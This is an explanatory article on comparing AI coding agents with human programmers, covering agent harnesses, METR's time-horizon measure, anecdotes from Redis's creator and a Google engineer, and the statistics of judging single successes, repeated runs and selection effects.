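# Whether AI coding agents outperform human programmers on open-ended engineering tasks, and what a single case can show

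## What is compared when an agent is set against a programmer

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the results over many steps with little human help. Older programming assistants only suggested the next few lines of code, whereas an agent takes a description of what the program should do, works on it for minutes or days, and returns the files. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Since 2025, contest organisers, companies and researchers have repeatedly compared agents with human programmers and reached opposite conclusions. Some of the disagreement arises because the models change quickly, but a good deal of it arises because people use the word "outperform" for different measurements.

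### The agent, its harness and a working session

The model at the centre of an agent only takes in material and produces text. Everything else comes from the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Suppose the owner of a web shop asks an agent why the checkout page fails for customers in Norway. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and running commands. The model responds with a single tool call, perhaps a search for the code that handles Norwegian postcodes. The harness runs the search, adds the output to the record of the session and sends the whole record back. The model then opens a file, changes a line, runs the shop's tests, finds that one now fails, and tries again. The loop ends when the model submits its work or uses up its allowance of tokens, the word fragments AI companies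 use to measure what a model reads and writes. In a long session the record becomes too long for the model to take in at once, so the harness also has to shorten it or keep notes. Some harnesses run many copies of the agent side by side.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tailors the harness, which it calls the scaffold, to each new model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and repair spurious failures before launching six independent runs on each task of the real test. The harness can also affect scores unintentionally. When METR replaced its testing software and reran five models on the same tasks, two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes this to some sensitivity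 to the harness, though the effect on the models' overall ratings was modest. A result therefore applies to a model in a particular harness with a particular budget, even when only the model is named.

### What makes a task open-ended

An open-ended engineering task has many acceptable solutions of differing quality. Fixing a bug to make one failing test pass is not open-ended in this sense. A test is a small program that checks another program. The programmer may be able to change the code in several ways to make it pass, but the test either passes or fails, and a machine can check which in a second.

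A contest problem comes closer to open-ended engineering. The organisers might ask for a program that packs parcels into as few vans as possible. Any method is allowed, and usually nobody knows the best possible answer, but the organisers fix the scoring formula in advance, so anyone can rank the entries. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends tests of this sort, including AlgoTune, in which AI systems try to speed up numerical programs. Scores on these tests can keep rising long after an agent has passed the best human entry.

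A bakery chain with sixty shops might want a program to plan its nightly deliveries. The routes should be short, but drivers must also be able to follow the plan, shop managers want their bread before seven, and somebody will have to change the program when a shop opens or a bridge closes. Nobody has a formula for how many kilometres a readable plan is worth, so a judge has to weigh these things, and two competent judges may disagree.

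Sometimes the grading alone decides whether a task counts as open-ended or as something closer to an ordinary automatic test. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, give the example of GDPval, a set of long professional tasks that OpenAI designed for expert reviewers to grade by hand. Many published scores come from a version graded by a language model, and that version works much more like an automatic test.

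This distinction matters for every comparison with people, because agents are strongest on tasks that are easy to check. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a machine can tell which attempts succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task specified precisely enough for an automatic test is also specified precisely enough to train on. METR found that its agents' results dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. A win on tasks with automatic checks is therefore weak evidence about tasks without them, such as the bakery example. Automatic tests can also underrate agents, which may fail because of a login puzzle or a rate limit that a human helper would have cleared in a minute.

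### Four comparisons that go by one name

A human baseline is the measured result of people who did the same task. Many claims about agents and programmers have no such baseline behind them, or have one for a different question. Four comparisons turn up again and again:

- An agent alone against a person alone: a contest gives a model and the human finalists the same problem and the same ten hours.
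- An assisted programmer, meaning a person who works with AI tools, against an unassisted one: a company times its staff on forty repairs and allows the tools on a random half of them.
- An agent against a finished human solution: an agent writes a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run), and its makers test it against one that people have refined for decades.
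- An agent against an estimate of how long people would have taken: an agent rebuilds a program in four days, and an engineer reckons that a team would have needed a year.

Both the contest and the company's trial measure people working on the task. The trial, though, measures a person paired with the tool, and that person may have caught the tool's mistakes. A result credited to an agent can also include human work. Kapoor and colleagues allow human helpers to get an agent past incidental obstacles in long runs, and they warn that without a careful record of the help, the headline result overstates what the agent did by itself.

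The old compiler is also difficult to compare with an agent's work for other reasons. Its developers had years to work on it and users to satisfy. An agent with internet access may also find the solution its work is being compared with, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent solved the problem or looked up the answer. The engineer's year is an estimate of work nobody did, so a comparison based on it can be no more reliable than the estimate.

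Even a proper human baseline depends on which programmers were tested. METR's contractors are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. They start with no knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An agent that matches them has matched capable newcomers, but not necessarily an engineer who has maintained the code for six years.

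For work that has no automatic score, Epoch AI suggests using judges from fields where people already assess one another. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for human contestants.

### How the yardstick picks the winner

In the bakery example, now with invented numbers, the chain gives the job to an experienced programmer at $90 an hour and, separately, to an agent, and wants a demonstration on Friday. Twenty copies of the agent run for ten hours overnight at $180 each. The next day an employee, also paid $90 an hour, spends four hours choosing the best of the twenty programs. The programmer needs thirty hours.

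| Yardstick | Agent | Programmer | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours until a program works | 14 | 30 | Agent |
| Money | $3,960 | $2,700 | Programmer |
| Routes on Friday, against the present ones | 11% shorter | 7% shorter | Agent |
| Best routes ever reached | 11% shorter | 14% shorter, by a specialist firm's program ten years in the making | People, though not this one |
| Repairs over the following year | 25 hours | 10 hours | Programmer |

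An honest report could lead with any of these rows, and small changes in the set-up reverse the results. If the chain runs a single copy and spends one hour checking it, the bill falls to $270, but a typical copy shortens the routes by only 5%, so the agent wins on cost and loses on Friday's quality. The time budget, meaning the time each side may use, can also decide the result in advance, since the programmer would have nothing to show if the demonstration moved to the first morning.

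Real costs are just as hard to establish. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed long agent runs and found reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to the difficulty of the task. Speed is the measure that most reliably favours agents. METR finds that they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they need fewer steps and look up less.

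### METR's time horizon

The best-known figure for what agents can do uses human working time as a ruler. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (for one hour and four hours this gives two hours, so a single slow person counts for less). It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures, which in simple form is

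p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's figures for the best public models of early 2026, which are about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80%. These figures put β at roughly two thirds, which makes the curve shallow enough that an agent would still fail about a third of the tasks that take a person four hours.

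The latest value is about one human work week. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure for METR in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the result for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This is faster than even people inside METR expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had put the median guess for the end of the year at 24 hours.

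The exact task length is less reliable than the direction of the trend. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. METR later warned that its old set of tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. It had timed real people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, and the human times in the new set are mostly estimates too. The headline number therefore rests largely on estimated human times, the weakest of the four comparisons. It also depends on the curve METR fits to the data. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves would lower the 50% figure for recent models by up to 35%.

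A time horizon of a week means that an agent is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people a week, not that it beats programmers half the time, as is often assumed. The human times are used only to sort the tasks by length, and they leave out attempts at which people failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included those attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than a tenth. The success rate of one half is also an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at a little over two hours, always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

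Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond half an hour difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's main score also records only success or failure, so it doesn't measure whether one program is better than another, which is most of what the bakery cares about. An expert who finishes nine out of ten week-long jobs is more dependable than an agent that finishes five, but the agent may still be the better buy if it costs little and someone can cheaply check which five worked.

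### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now succeed about half the time on checkable software tasks that would take a skilled person a week. Kapoor and colleagues list a C compiler, a million-line browser and a rebuilt web framework among the things agents have produced in long runs. They found that agents stay coherent over long coding tasks when the harness is good, but remain brittle when they have to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

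AI models still lag on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its own researchers to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving on the design task, though. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

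In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on jobs its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, all at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes and nine minutes, which would put the extrapolations at roughly nine and six hours. Observers disagree about what the gap means. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of it, since METR's are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while an employee's request depends on earlier conversations and unwritten conventions in the code base.

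## Two programmers' anecdotes: a Redis bug and a Google prototype

METR's time horizon averages over many tasks, but much of the public argument about coding agents rests on single cases in which a well-known engineer tries a model on a problem they know thoroughly and writes about what happened. Two such stories support opposite conclusions. In May 2025 Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, described a bug for which he found a good solution and a leading model did not. In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote that an agent had produced in an hour what her team had built in a year.

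### The Redis bug

Redis keeps its data in a computer's working memory to answer quickly. Sanfilippo was working on a new data type, the vector set, which stores items as long lists of numbers and finds the items whose numbers are most alike. A shop could use one to suggest products similar to the one a customer is looking at. To avoid checking every item, Redis links each item to some of its closest matches, and a search follows these links from item to item. In Sanfilippo's design every link runs both ways, so if A links to B, then B links to A.

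When Redis loads a vector set from disk, it also reads the links between vectors, because recomputing them would take about 100 times as long. A damaged file can therefore contain a link from vector A to vector B with no link back, which causes no problem until someone deletes B. Redis then uses B's links to find which vectors to remove B from, but A isn't among them, so A keeps a link to memory that no longer holds B. The next search to follow that link reads whatever is there now. This kind of bug, called a use-after-free, can crash a program, and attackers can sometimes exploit it.

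The obvious fix is to follow every link and check that there is a link back. Sanfilippo wrote this version himself, and his fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program randomly damaged data, stopped finding the bug. But loading 20 million items now took about 90 seconds instead of 45, so he asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a chat, for a much faster way. He recounts this under his online name, antirez, in *Human coders are still better than LLMs* (large language models).

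Gemini's best suggestion was to keep each item's links in sorted order, so the program could find a link by repeatedly halving the list. With only 16 or 32 links in a list, Sanfilippo wasn't sure this would be any faster. He asked for a better idea, but Gemini didn't offer one.

He then proposed a checklist. The program goes through all the links once, recording each in a form that ignores its direction. When the same link turns up from the other end, the program crosses it off, so any link left at the end is one-sided. Gemini rated this above sorting but warned about the time needed to build the entries.

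Next he saw that he could do without the list. XOR combines two numbers bit by bit, and any number combined with itself gives zero. The program can turn each link into a number and XOR them all into one running total. In an undamaged file every link comes up twice, once from each end, so the pairs cancel and the total finishes at zero. Suppose the links A–B, B–C and A–C have the codes 6, 3 and 5. If only A–B lacks its return link, the total finishes at 6 and Redis can reject the file. But if all three lack their return links, 6 XOR 3 gives 5, 5 XOR 5 gives 0, and the damaged file passes.

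Sanfilippo had expected such collisions and asked Gemini to assess them. Gemini correctly explained that the codes came from memory addresses, which resemble one another, so three bad links could cancel by accident. Sanfilippo added that an attacker could often guess the addresses. Gemini again offered no good remedy. Sanfilippo's solution was to pass each link, together with a secret random value, through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number. If the hash is good, the odds of an accidental cancellation fall to roughly one in 2^128, and an attacker who doesn't know the secret is unlikely to be able to cause one. Gemini assessed this version favourably.

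Sanfilippo concluded that current AI was useful but "so incredibly behind human intelligence", and that people were still better at devising strange, imprecise solutions. He also conceded that he might have started thinking along these lines only because he had a "smart duck" to talk to, a reference to programmers' habit of explaining bugs aloud to a rubber duck.

When Sanfilippo published the post, he had not yet built the final version and was only fairly sure he would use it. He did use a variant, which appears in the source code of Redis 8.0.4. His function in *mixer.h* scrambles a link with two secret values and gives the same result from either end. The code in *vset.c* draws the secrets at random during loading and rejects the file if the check fails. A copy of the development code on the hosting site GitVerse still contained the check in August 2026.

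Sanfilippo's idea holds up well, since it went into a widely used product and stayed there. The evidence about the model is much weaker. Gemini answered in a chat window, with no harness that would have let it time its suggestions on real data, so this was not a test of a coding agent. Sanfilippo also reached the last version by answering objections that came partly from Gemini, so the contest was between a model and an expert using the same model. He had written the data structure himself, and many competent programmers would probably have stopped at the sorted lists too.

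Despite these objections, the anecdote still shows that the two sides looked for different kinds of solution. Gemini looked for a faster way to be certain, while Sanfilippo accepted a negligible chance of error because the check was an optional extra protection and users would not accept much extra loading time for it. An automatic test that checked only whether the bug was gone would have missed this difference, because it would have counted his first, slow repair, which already satisfied the fuzzer, as a success.

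### An hour against a year

Dogan works on the Gemini API, which developers use to build on Google's models. Her team had been working since the previous year on a distributed agent orchestrator, which coordinates many AI agents working on the same job. Over the New Year holiday she tried Claude Code, made by Google's competitor Anthropic, on the same task. She wrote on X on 3 January 2026 that she had given Claude Code a description of the problem and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the post on his blog, and according to PPC Land's *Google engineers Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026), it drew 5.4 million views within hours.

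Her post acknowledged that her colleagues had several options and did not agree on one, and that the agent's result was not perfect. In replies she added that the description was three paragraphs long and contained no confidential detail, and that she was building a toy version on top of existing ideas to evaluate the agent. She could hardly have tried it on the real system, because Google allowed its staff to use Claude Code only for open-source projects.

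A day later she gave more detail, according to an update to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026). Google had built several versions of the system over the year, each with trade-offs and none a clear winner. An agent given the best of the surviving ideas can generate "a decent toy version" in about an hour, which is a useful starting point but not something a company could run its business on. She wrote that it takes years to learn which ideas last in a real product, and that the building isn't so hard after that.

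The hour and the year therefore measure different work. Her team spent the year building several versions and finding out which design was worth having, while the agent spent the hour building a small version of one design. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, also replied that AI "cuts through bureaucracy", because an agent will produce a first version even when the organisation is undecided. If he is right, the team spent part of the year reaching agreement, and a single engineer without AI would have saved that time too. Nobody compared the agent with Dogan herself writing the toy version by hand over the same holiday, which might have taken her days or weeks, but hardly a year.

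Dogan's most interesting claim, in a reply that PPC Land quotes, is that by the end of the year she knew which architecture was best, and the agent "was able to come up with it without instructions". This fits awkwardly with her other remark, that agents do well when someone prompts them with the ideas that survived. The prompt would show how much of the answer it contained, but The Decoder, Willison and PPC Land all describe it without printing it. Even a short prompt can steer an agent towards the right design, because someone who has spent a year on a problem knows which requirements matter and leaves out the ones that led nowhere. Gene Sobolev, another engineer, told Dogan that he had rebuilt a system in a couple of hours "only because I worked on it for 3 years", whereas a new idea had taken him months to understand.

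On its strongest reading, Dogan's report is that rebuilding something a programmer already understands now takes very little effort, and that an agent can fill in sensible design choices its user did not spell out. There is good reason to believe her surprise was real. She had nothing obvious to gain from praising a competitor's product in public, and when someone asked when Gemini would reach the same level, she said Google was working hard on both the model and the harness.

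### What the two accounts leave out

Neither story contains enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

| | Redis bug, May 2025 | Google prototype, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One conversation | Number unknown; she went on revising the result |
| Model and settings | Gemini 2.5 Pro in a chat window, settings unknown | Claude Code, model and settings unknown |
| Judge | Sanfilippo | Dogan |
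| Human effort behind the prompt | Hours unknown; he had written the data structure | Three paragraphs, after a year of trials by her team |
| Other side of the comparison | An expert using the same model | Several versions by a team, with no fixed time budget |

The number of attempts matters because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Gemini might have given Sanfilippo a better idea if he had asked it twenty times, and twenty fresh attempts at Dogan's prototype might have included some useless ones. The missing settings matter because they can also change the result. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, was running it on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by default at the time, and Dogan may have done the same, but a reader can't tell. The size of the audience doesn't show how typical the results are, since posts like these spread because they are surprising.

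Neither case had an independent judge. Both programmers assessed a contest in which they had a stake, and Dogan judged the agent's design partly by its likeness to one she already favoured. But an outsider would have been a worse judge in some respects. Only someone who had watched the alternatives fail could recognise the agent's architecture as the one that had outlasted them, and no automatic test checks for that. Dogan advised sceptics to try agents on something complex in a field where they are already expert, so that they can judge the results. This is a good way to find out what an agent's work is like, but it doesn't show how often the work will be that good.

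### Sanfilippo's second verdict

By the time of Dogan's post, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez) was also changing his mind. In July 2025 he was still telling programmers to avoid agents and to copy code by hand between their files and the chat window, so that they followed every step. He promised to be the first to switch once agents did superb work. In January 2026 he published *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*. It describes four jobs that took him hours instead of weeks and concludes that for most projects it no longer makes sense to write the code yourself, except for fun.

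One of the four jobs closely resembles Dogan's experiment. Sanfilippo had recently changed the internals of Redis Streams, another of the database's data types, and had a design document for the work. He gave the document to Claude Code, which reproduced the changes in 20 minutes or less, most of it spent waiting for him to approve its commands. This is a cleaner comparison than Dogan's, because Sanfilippo had already done the same work himself and the agent worked from a specific document. The design came first, so the 20 minutes covered only the coding.

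In May 2026, antirez described a larger project, adding an array type to Redis with the help of agents, which gives some idea of the human effort that such figures leave out. It took four months, some of them full-time. He spent the first month on the specification alone, at first by hand and then in discussion with Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. In the second month, while an agent wrote the code, he realised that his storage layout would waste huge amounts of memory when a user chose a very large index, and he redesigned it. Then he read all the code line by line. It worked and had extensive tests, but he found many small inefficiencies and design errors and rewrote many modules. He thought he could have built a less ambitious array type in the same time without AI. He concluded that for high-quality system programming "you have to still be fully involved".

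Two months after publishing that account, antirez wrote in *Control the ideas, not the code* (July 2026) that he still checked all the AI-written code that went into Redis but believed the checking "to be mostly pointless". He argued that nobody can properly review 5,000 new lines a day, and that reading code takes time away from testing and from thinking about what the software should do. He also wrote that newer models had become better reviewers than he was. He was preparing a change that halves the memory used by sorted sets, another Redis data type, and he expected Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find far more errors in it than he would, including race conditions, which are faults that appear only when operations overlap in a particular order. He kept reviewing out of respect for users who would open the files and edit them by hand.

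He clearly trusts the code more than he did. Better models explain part of this, since he dates his doubts about reviewing to the release of GPT-5.5. He had also come to see many of his own objections as matters of taste, and he found far worse code in Redis files that other people had written. Still, his claim about the sorted sets is a forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with his experience earlier in the year, when he read the array code and found plenty that he wanted to fix. A count of the faults he found and the faults the models found would have been better evidence than his verdict, but the post doesn't give one.

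His view of the finished product changed less. In June 2026 antirez still held that AI-written code falls short of the best hand-written software in structure and economy, but usually beats code of decent quality if someone manages the process well. He didn't retract this in July. This is probably his most useful answer to the question of who writes better code, because it depends on which human programmers the AI is compared with.

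He also still thinks that the important ideas come from people. In 2025 his example was the trick with XOR. In July 2026 he wrote that models are very good at locally optimal code and worse, "but improving", with big ideas. DwarfStar is his program for running language models on one's own computer. Agents wrote all of the code that lets it run two such models, and he insists that nobody could get the same result just by asking for it. In an early 2026 post on what he calls automatic programming, he writes more generally that the same model gives vastly different results depending on who is guiding it. If that is true, a report of an agent's success that doesn't describe the guidance omits one of the main causes.

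It is now difficult to test whether newer models could have found the XOR trick on their own. The post and the Redis source code are public, so a model that produced the trick today might have been trained on it.

The July post is most convincing as advice about how an expert should spend a working day. Sanfilippo would put the hours he now spends on review into more testing, new optimisations and plain-language descriptions of how each data structure works, which a later programmer could read before instructing an agent. The advice assumes readers can already judge a design without studying the code. He is unsure whether it suits young programmers, who may not yet be able to. He thinks they should still learn to write programs, and suggests they build a small interpreter or database instead of checking an AI's output.

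## What one result can and cannot establish

The Redis bug and the Google prototype are both single cases, meaning one task, project or contest, whatever its size, that somebody reports as evidence. People drew general conclusions about coding agents from each. Whether one case can support a conclusion depends on the kind of claim, and "agents can do this now" can mean at least three things.

### Existence, frequency and comparison

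An existence claim is that something has happened at least once and so is possible, for example that an agent has built a working hotel booking system from a one-page description. A frequency claim is that this happens in a given share of attempts, say six in ten. A comparative claim is that agents do better than people on a stated class of tasks, such as building booking systems for small businesses.

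One success proves that an agent can do the task, however many other attempts have failed, provided the system works and the agent built it. It gives very little information about how often agents succeed, and none about how people would have done.

A single failure shows less. It refutes the claim that agents always succeed, which hardly anyone makes, and leaves open whether they can succeed at all. Mathematics provides a clear example, because a computer can check a formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI models 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and asked for a proof or a disproof of each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to settle the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a statement about networks, in an attempt that cost more than $540. In a later attempt, with a different budget and possibly a different set-up, it proved the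 conjecture for $363. Anyone who had seen only the first attempt might have concluded that the model could not solve the problem.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run simulations and interpret the results, keeps these claims apart. The researchers ran each prompt five times and write that five runs support existence claims but that prevalence "remains untested".

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) states the claim that AI can do research mathematics using "some" for each missing detail: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will manage some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Claims about programming often omit the same details. An existence claim is true if it holds for at least one set of details, but a frequency claim needs a number for the success rate, and that number is meaningless until the other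 details are specified.

### How little one success says about the rate

Statisticians have an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, for working out which success rates are compatible with a result. At the 95% level, it keeps every rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would turn up at least 2.5% of the time, and likewise for a result at least as bad. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the simple form it takes when all n attempts succeed. The interval then runs from

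0.025^(1/n)

up to 100%. For one success in one attempt the lower limit is 2.5%, because an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time has exactly that chance of succeeding on its only try.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lowest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 72 | 95% |

After one success, the agent's success rate may be anything from 2.5% to 100%, and after one failure, anything from 0% to 97.5%. Five successes in a row are still compatible with an agent that fails slightly more often than it succeeds. Showing that an agent is 95% reliable takes 72 successes with no failures.

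The calculation treats the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, and its result applies only to what the attempts sampled. Five successes on the hotel's booking system give a range for the success rate on that system. If the five attempts were on different tasks, the range applies to the collection the tasks came from, and only if they are a random sample of it.

An agent's result on the same task can change from one run to the next. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times in the same set-up. The overall score barely moved, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.94 on a scale of 100. But of the 32 points in the test, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16, so a single run's results on half of the test were partly luck. The differences between runs can also be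 large. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a well-known set of 500 software repairs. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the problem. Even averaged over all 500 repairs, the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that improvements of two or three points are common when people compare systems, and this variation is enough to hide a real improvement of that size or make one appear where there is none.

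### What a win against a person shows

Comparing agents with humans also requires a human baseline, and a baseline of one person adds little. If an agent builds the booking system and one person tries and fails, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100% for the agent and 0% to 97.5% for the person, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

A direct contest is easier to interpret, but one win is still weak evidence, because an agent evenly matched with a programmer would win half the time. It would win five in a row with a probability of one in 32, or about 3%, which is surprising by the usual standards of statistics. Five straight wins are strong evidence against the idea that people are much better, since a programmer who normally beat the agent nine times out of ten would lose five in a row only once in 100,000 series. They are much less useful for telling a slightly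 better agent from an equal one.

The 3% figure also holds only if one such series took place. If twenty groups each run five contests between evenly matched sides, there is a 47% chance that the agent wins all five in at least one group, and that group has the most striking result to publish.

The number of contests needed depends on the size of the gap between the two sides and on how much each side's results vary. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured both for AI agents competing with one another. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and had up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then scored the resulting program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715. They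 ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each.

Identical runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread between the six averages. When the researchers compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the harnesses apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model from the same family clearly did better on average, but when each model was run once, the smaller one still came out ahead 28% of the time.

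These figures show how easily a comparison of one or three runs can go wrong when the sides are close. They come from one task and from agents of similar strength, so they can't be used to work out how many contests a comparison with people would need. Human results also vary between programmers and from day to day, and a contest with one human entrant can't measure that variation.

### A success chosen from many attempts

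The arithmetic so far assumes that someone would have reported the result whatever it was, which usually isn't true. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases people see are not a fair sample of the cases that occurred. It can leave even a genuine success with almost no value as evidence.

Suppose an agent's true success rate on hotel booking systems is either 2% or 50%, and a reader thinks the two are equally likely. A hotel picks the task in advance, runs the agent once and promises to publish the outcome. If the agent succeeds, the reader should be about 96% sure that the rate is 50%, because success is 25 times as likely at that rate as at 2%.

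Now suppose that 200 people try the agent on a booking system, and the reader hears from one of those for whom it worked. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is easy to find. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 98%. If it succeeds on 50%, the chance is almost exactly 100%. The reader would probably have seen a success story either way, so their confidence in the higher rate should rise only from 50% to 50.4%.

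| Attempts behind the reported success | Chance of at least one success if the rate is 2% | The same if the rate is 50% | How many times likelier under 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 18% | 99.9% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 64% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 98% | nearly 100% | 1.02 |

Nobody in this example has cheated or exaggerated, but the success is weaker evidence for readers than for the person who posted it. That person may have tried once, on a task chosen beforehand, and can reasonably be impressed. Readers saw the post only because the attempt worked. Dogan's surprise was likewise better evidence for her than for the millions who read about it.

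Counting the failures solves the problem. If all 200 people report back, a success rate of 2% should produce about four successes and a rate of 50% about a hundred, which are easy to tell apart. In practice, as Tao puts it, "successes are announced and failures are not", so the announced solutions are what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". The number of attempts, the computing bill and the amount of human help often go unreported too.

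Two attempts to measure AI's success rate in mathematics show why failures need to be counted along with successes. Early in 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to Erdős's problems were attracting attention, a new database of AI attempts at those problems put the success rate at one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of 68 difficult conjectures before testing any model and reported every outcome. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them in one attempt each, and the other four models settled none. The conjectures were chosen because a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, so settling two is striking, but a reader who had seen only the two proofs could not have known about the 66 failures.

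### Keeping the best of several attempts

One person can produce the same effect by running an agent k times and scoring only the best attempt, which is called best-of-k. The formula for the 200 people applies here too. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes two measures for repeated attempts: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. For an agent with a 70% success rate and five attempts, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 17%. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both, as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound.

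The figure that matters to a buyer depends mostly on whether anyone can tell which attempt worked. If the hotel has a reliable automatic test, it can run the agent ten times, keep a program that passes and pay for ten runs. Without a test, somebody has to examine ten booking systems, and an owner who picks one at random has a 20% chance of getting one that works.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it fails when success depends mainly on the task. An agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine has an average success rate of 10%. From that rate, the formula would predict a 65% chance of solving a task within ten tries, but the true share stays at 10%. The results on Erdős's conjectures partly fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. Further attempts, some with larger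 budgets, raised the number settled from two to five. But 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures settled none of them, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000.

Best-of-k also affects comparisons in which judges rank programs by quality instead of passing or failing them. Suppose twenty copies of an agent and one programmer each write a program, and all 21 programs are equally likely to be the best. One of the agent's programs will then take first place 95% of the time. This is a fair result for a customer who wants the best program and can afford twenty runs. It is no evidence that the agent is the better programmer, because an equally good person with twenty fresh attempts would do just as well.

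Researchers have to choose the best attempt before anyone sees the final scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best of three attempts using one set of flights and scored it on another. This improved the median result by 0.0081, a real gain for three times the computation. Choosing after seeing the final scores would have counted luck as quality, an error that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against.

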